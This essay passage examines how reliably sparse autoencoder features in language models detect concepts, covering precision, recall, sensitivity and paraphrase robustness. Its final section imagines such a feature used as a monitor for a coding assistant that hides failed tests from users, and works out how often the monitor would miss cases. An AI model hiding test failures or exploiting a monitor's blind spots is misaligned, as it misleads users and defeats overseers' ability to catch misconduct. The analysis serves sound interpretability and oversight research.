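This is an excellent detector by the standards of AlexNet's monarch units. Even its weakest activations are strong evidence of Arabic script. Still, three quarters of the tokens that barely activate it are not Arabic script, and the top 20 examples would not show this.

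The feature also misses some Arabic text. In a few random examples, it did not activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", but another Arabic feature activated in exactly those places. A miss by one feature therefore doesn't mean that the autoencoder has missed the concept, though someone who monitors only that feature would still miss it.

Most concepts are harder to check with a program than an alphabet is. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They illustrated features with passages from the 20 that activated each one most strongly. For four features, they also had Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model, rate about 1,000 activations each, from 0 if the feature's description was irrelevant to the text to 3 if it fit the text cleanly. The strongest activations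 of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge were nearly all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones also occurred on references to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks, and received lower ratings.

Strong activations are rare, so it is easy to miss how far the ratings fell. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, points out that by Anthropic's own ratings, the median text that activates the feature is "irrelevant" to the bridge. The post compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid".

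Templeton and colleagues anticipate this worry. They argue that the largest activations influence the model's behaviour most, and that setting very weak activations to zero can improve precision without making the autoencoder much less accurate. This is a good argument for a higher threshold, but weak activations can be so numerous that they matter more in total than strong ones, as they did for the ResNet-50 units that Oikarinen and Weng tested. The four features were also chosen because they were easy to interpret, so typical features may do worse.

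Templeton and colleagues found recall harder to measure, because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and in each language the feature was the most active on average. This is encouraging, but an encyclopedia entry about the bridge is a very easy test.

### How often features miss similar text

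In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for misses without first writing a label. They collected 15 short passages that activated a feature, ten of them its strongest and five sampled with a preference for higher activations. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new passages with the traits these had in common. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of new passages that activate it. This is a form of recall measured on texts that resemble the feature's own examples, rather than on examples of a named concept.

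Poor imitation explains few of the cases in which a generated passage failed to activate its feature. Annotators compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed as indistinguishable from the real examples. Real examples got this rating 83% of the time.

The team tested autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. In one with about a million features, most features had high sensitivity, but scores ranged from 0 to 1. Sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with an automatic interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can use a feature's description to predict its activations. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less and eight at zero.

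With ten passages per feature, a score of 0.5 is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.76. But chance doesn't explain the low scores as a group. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.86, only about ten would score 0.5 or less.

Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. The average was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Smaller autoencoders of seven different designs showed the same trend. One known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature such as "math" stays off because a more specific one such as "algebra" is on. A larger dictionary has room for more specific features, so absorption could explain at least part of the decline.

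These averages leave out many features. Tian and colleagues excluded any feature with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens. They also required that at least 90% of a feature's passages still activate it when cut to about 21 tokens, since otherwise a failure might only mean that the passage was too short. This removed about 35% of features in the smaller autoencoders. In the larger ones, it removed 51% at 65,000 features and 79% at a million.

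So the figures of 0.85 to 0.87 cover only about a fifth of the features in the largest dictionaries. This is probably an easier fifth, since it leaves out the rarest features and those that depend on a long context. If the excluded features are also less sensitive, sensitivity falls more steeply with dictionary size than reported. The team tried other cut-offs for the shortened passages and adjusted for how often features activate, and the reported decline remained.

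In an appendix table, average "sensitivity" in the smaller autoencoders rises from 0.83 to 0.98, apparently because of the filter, but these figures could be the share of shortened passages that activate the feature, which the filter itself keeps above 0.9. One reason to doubt that they measure sensitivity is that plain ReLU autoencoders are among the best for Gemma in this table but the worst in the main results.

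### Surviving a paraphrase

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, used a stricter test, in which a feature that is active on a text has to stay active when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. They studied *TopK* autoencoders, which rank all features on each input and keep only the k highest, so whether a feature counts as "on" depends on its competition. (This k is unrelated to the one in top-k precision.)

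In autoencoders for GPT-2, common features, active on at least half of inputs, nearly always survived. Rare features, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, often did not. When the team increased the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features and k from 32 to 128, as people usually do together, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585. They then varied the two separately:

| Features kept (k) | Sensitivity of rare features | Inputs with a near-tie at the cutoff |
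|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size made almost no difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. A larger k lets the autoencoder reconstruct the model's activations more accurately, so it scores better on the usual measure of quality, but its rare features become less reliable.

The near-ties may explain this, because when k is large, many features have almost the same score around the cutoff and a slight change in wording can reorder them. The active features closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it.

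The proposed repair, *pairwise rank stabilization*, adds a training penalty when a feature that is active on the original text does not score clearly higher on the paraphrase than the features just below the cutoff. On texts not used to develop the method, this raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of accuracy in rebuilding activations. A paraphrase still switches off a rare feature 44% of the time. The gain was only 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where sensitivity was already 0.929, and the method made no real difference on Gemma-2-9B (−0.8 points).

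These results partly conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries and higher sensitivity when more features were active. The type of autoencoder can't be the whole explanation, because Tian and colleagues also included TopK autoencoders. The results may differ because the 2026 result concerns only rare features. A larger k makes features active more often on average, so the "rare" group contains different features at each value of k.

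Some failures are also legitimate, because a feature that responds to a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word. "Rare" is also relative. The Arabic feature is active on less than 0.2% of tokens, and the team left features active on less than 0.5% of inputs out of the averages because they were too rare.

### A feature as an alarm

Bricken and colleagues say that one possible use of their method is to monitor a model for a particular feature. Suppose a company wants to know when its coding assistant hides a failed test from the user. This happens in one response in 100,000, or 100 times in ten million responses. The company finds a feature for which the 20 responses that activate it most all hide a failed test.

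Suppose the feature separates these cases from other responses as well as the Arabic feature separates Arabic tokens from others. Suppose also that it has a recall of 90% for any activation above zero and 50% for a higher threshold. The company would then see:

| Threshold | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 responses | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| High activation | 50 | 50 | about 130 | 27% |
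| Any activation | 90 | 10 | about 2,750 | 3% |

The Arabic feature had precisions of 98% and 81% at the corresponding thresholds. The alarm is much less precise only because hidden failures are 130 times rarer than Arabic tokens.

The top 20 responses don't show any of the numbers in the other two rows, just as the top 60 photographs did not distinguish lamp units A and B. If the remaining 80 cases did not activate the feature at all, the company would miss them no matter how low it set the threshold.

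In practice, there could be far more false alarms, because the feature has an activation for every token and a response may have 500 tokens. If the false-positive rates in the example applied to each token, and any active token set off the alarm, about 13% of harmless responses would set it off at the lowest threshold, or 1.3 million in ten million. This assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower the number, but the company has to measure false alarms per response to know by how much.

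False alarms are fairly easy to find. With the rates in the table, a random sample of 100,000 ordinary responses would produce about 27. Misses are much harder to find, because at the lowest threshold only about one in a million of the responses that don't set off the alarm contains a failure. The company would need to collect failures without relying on the feature, for instance by rerunning the tests. If 45 of 50 such failures activated the feature, the estimated recall would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%.

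It could also generate cases, as Tian and colleagues did, but these would resemble the examples that already activate the feature. If all of those examples involve Python code, the feature could have a sensitivity of 1 and still miss every hidden failure in a spreadsheet.
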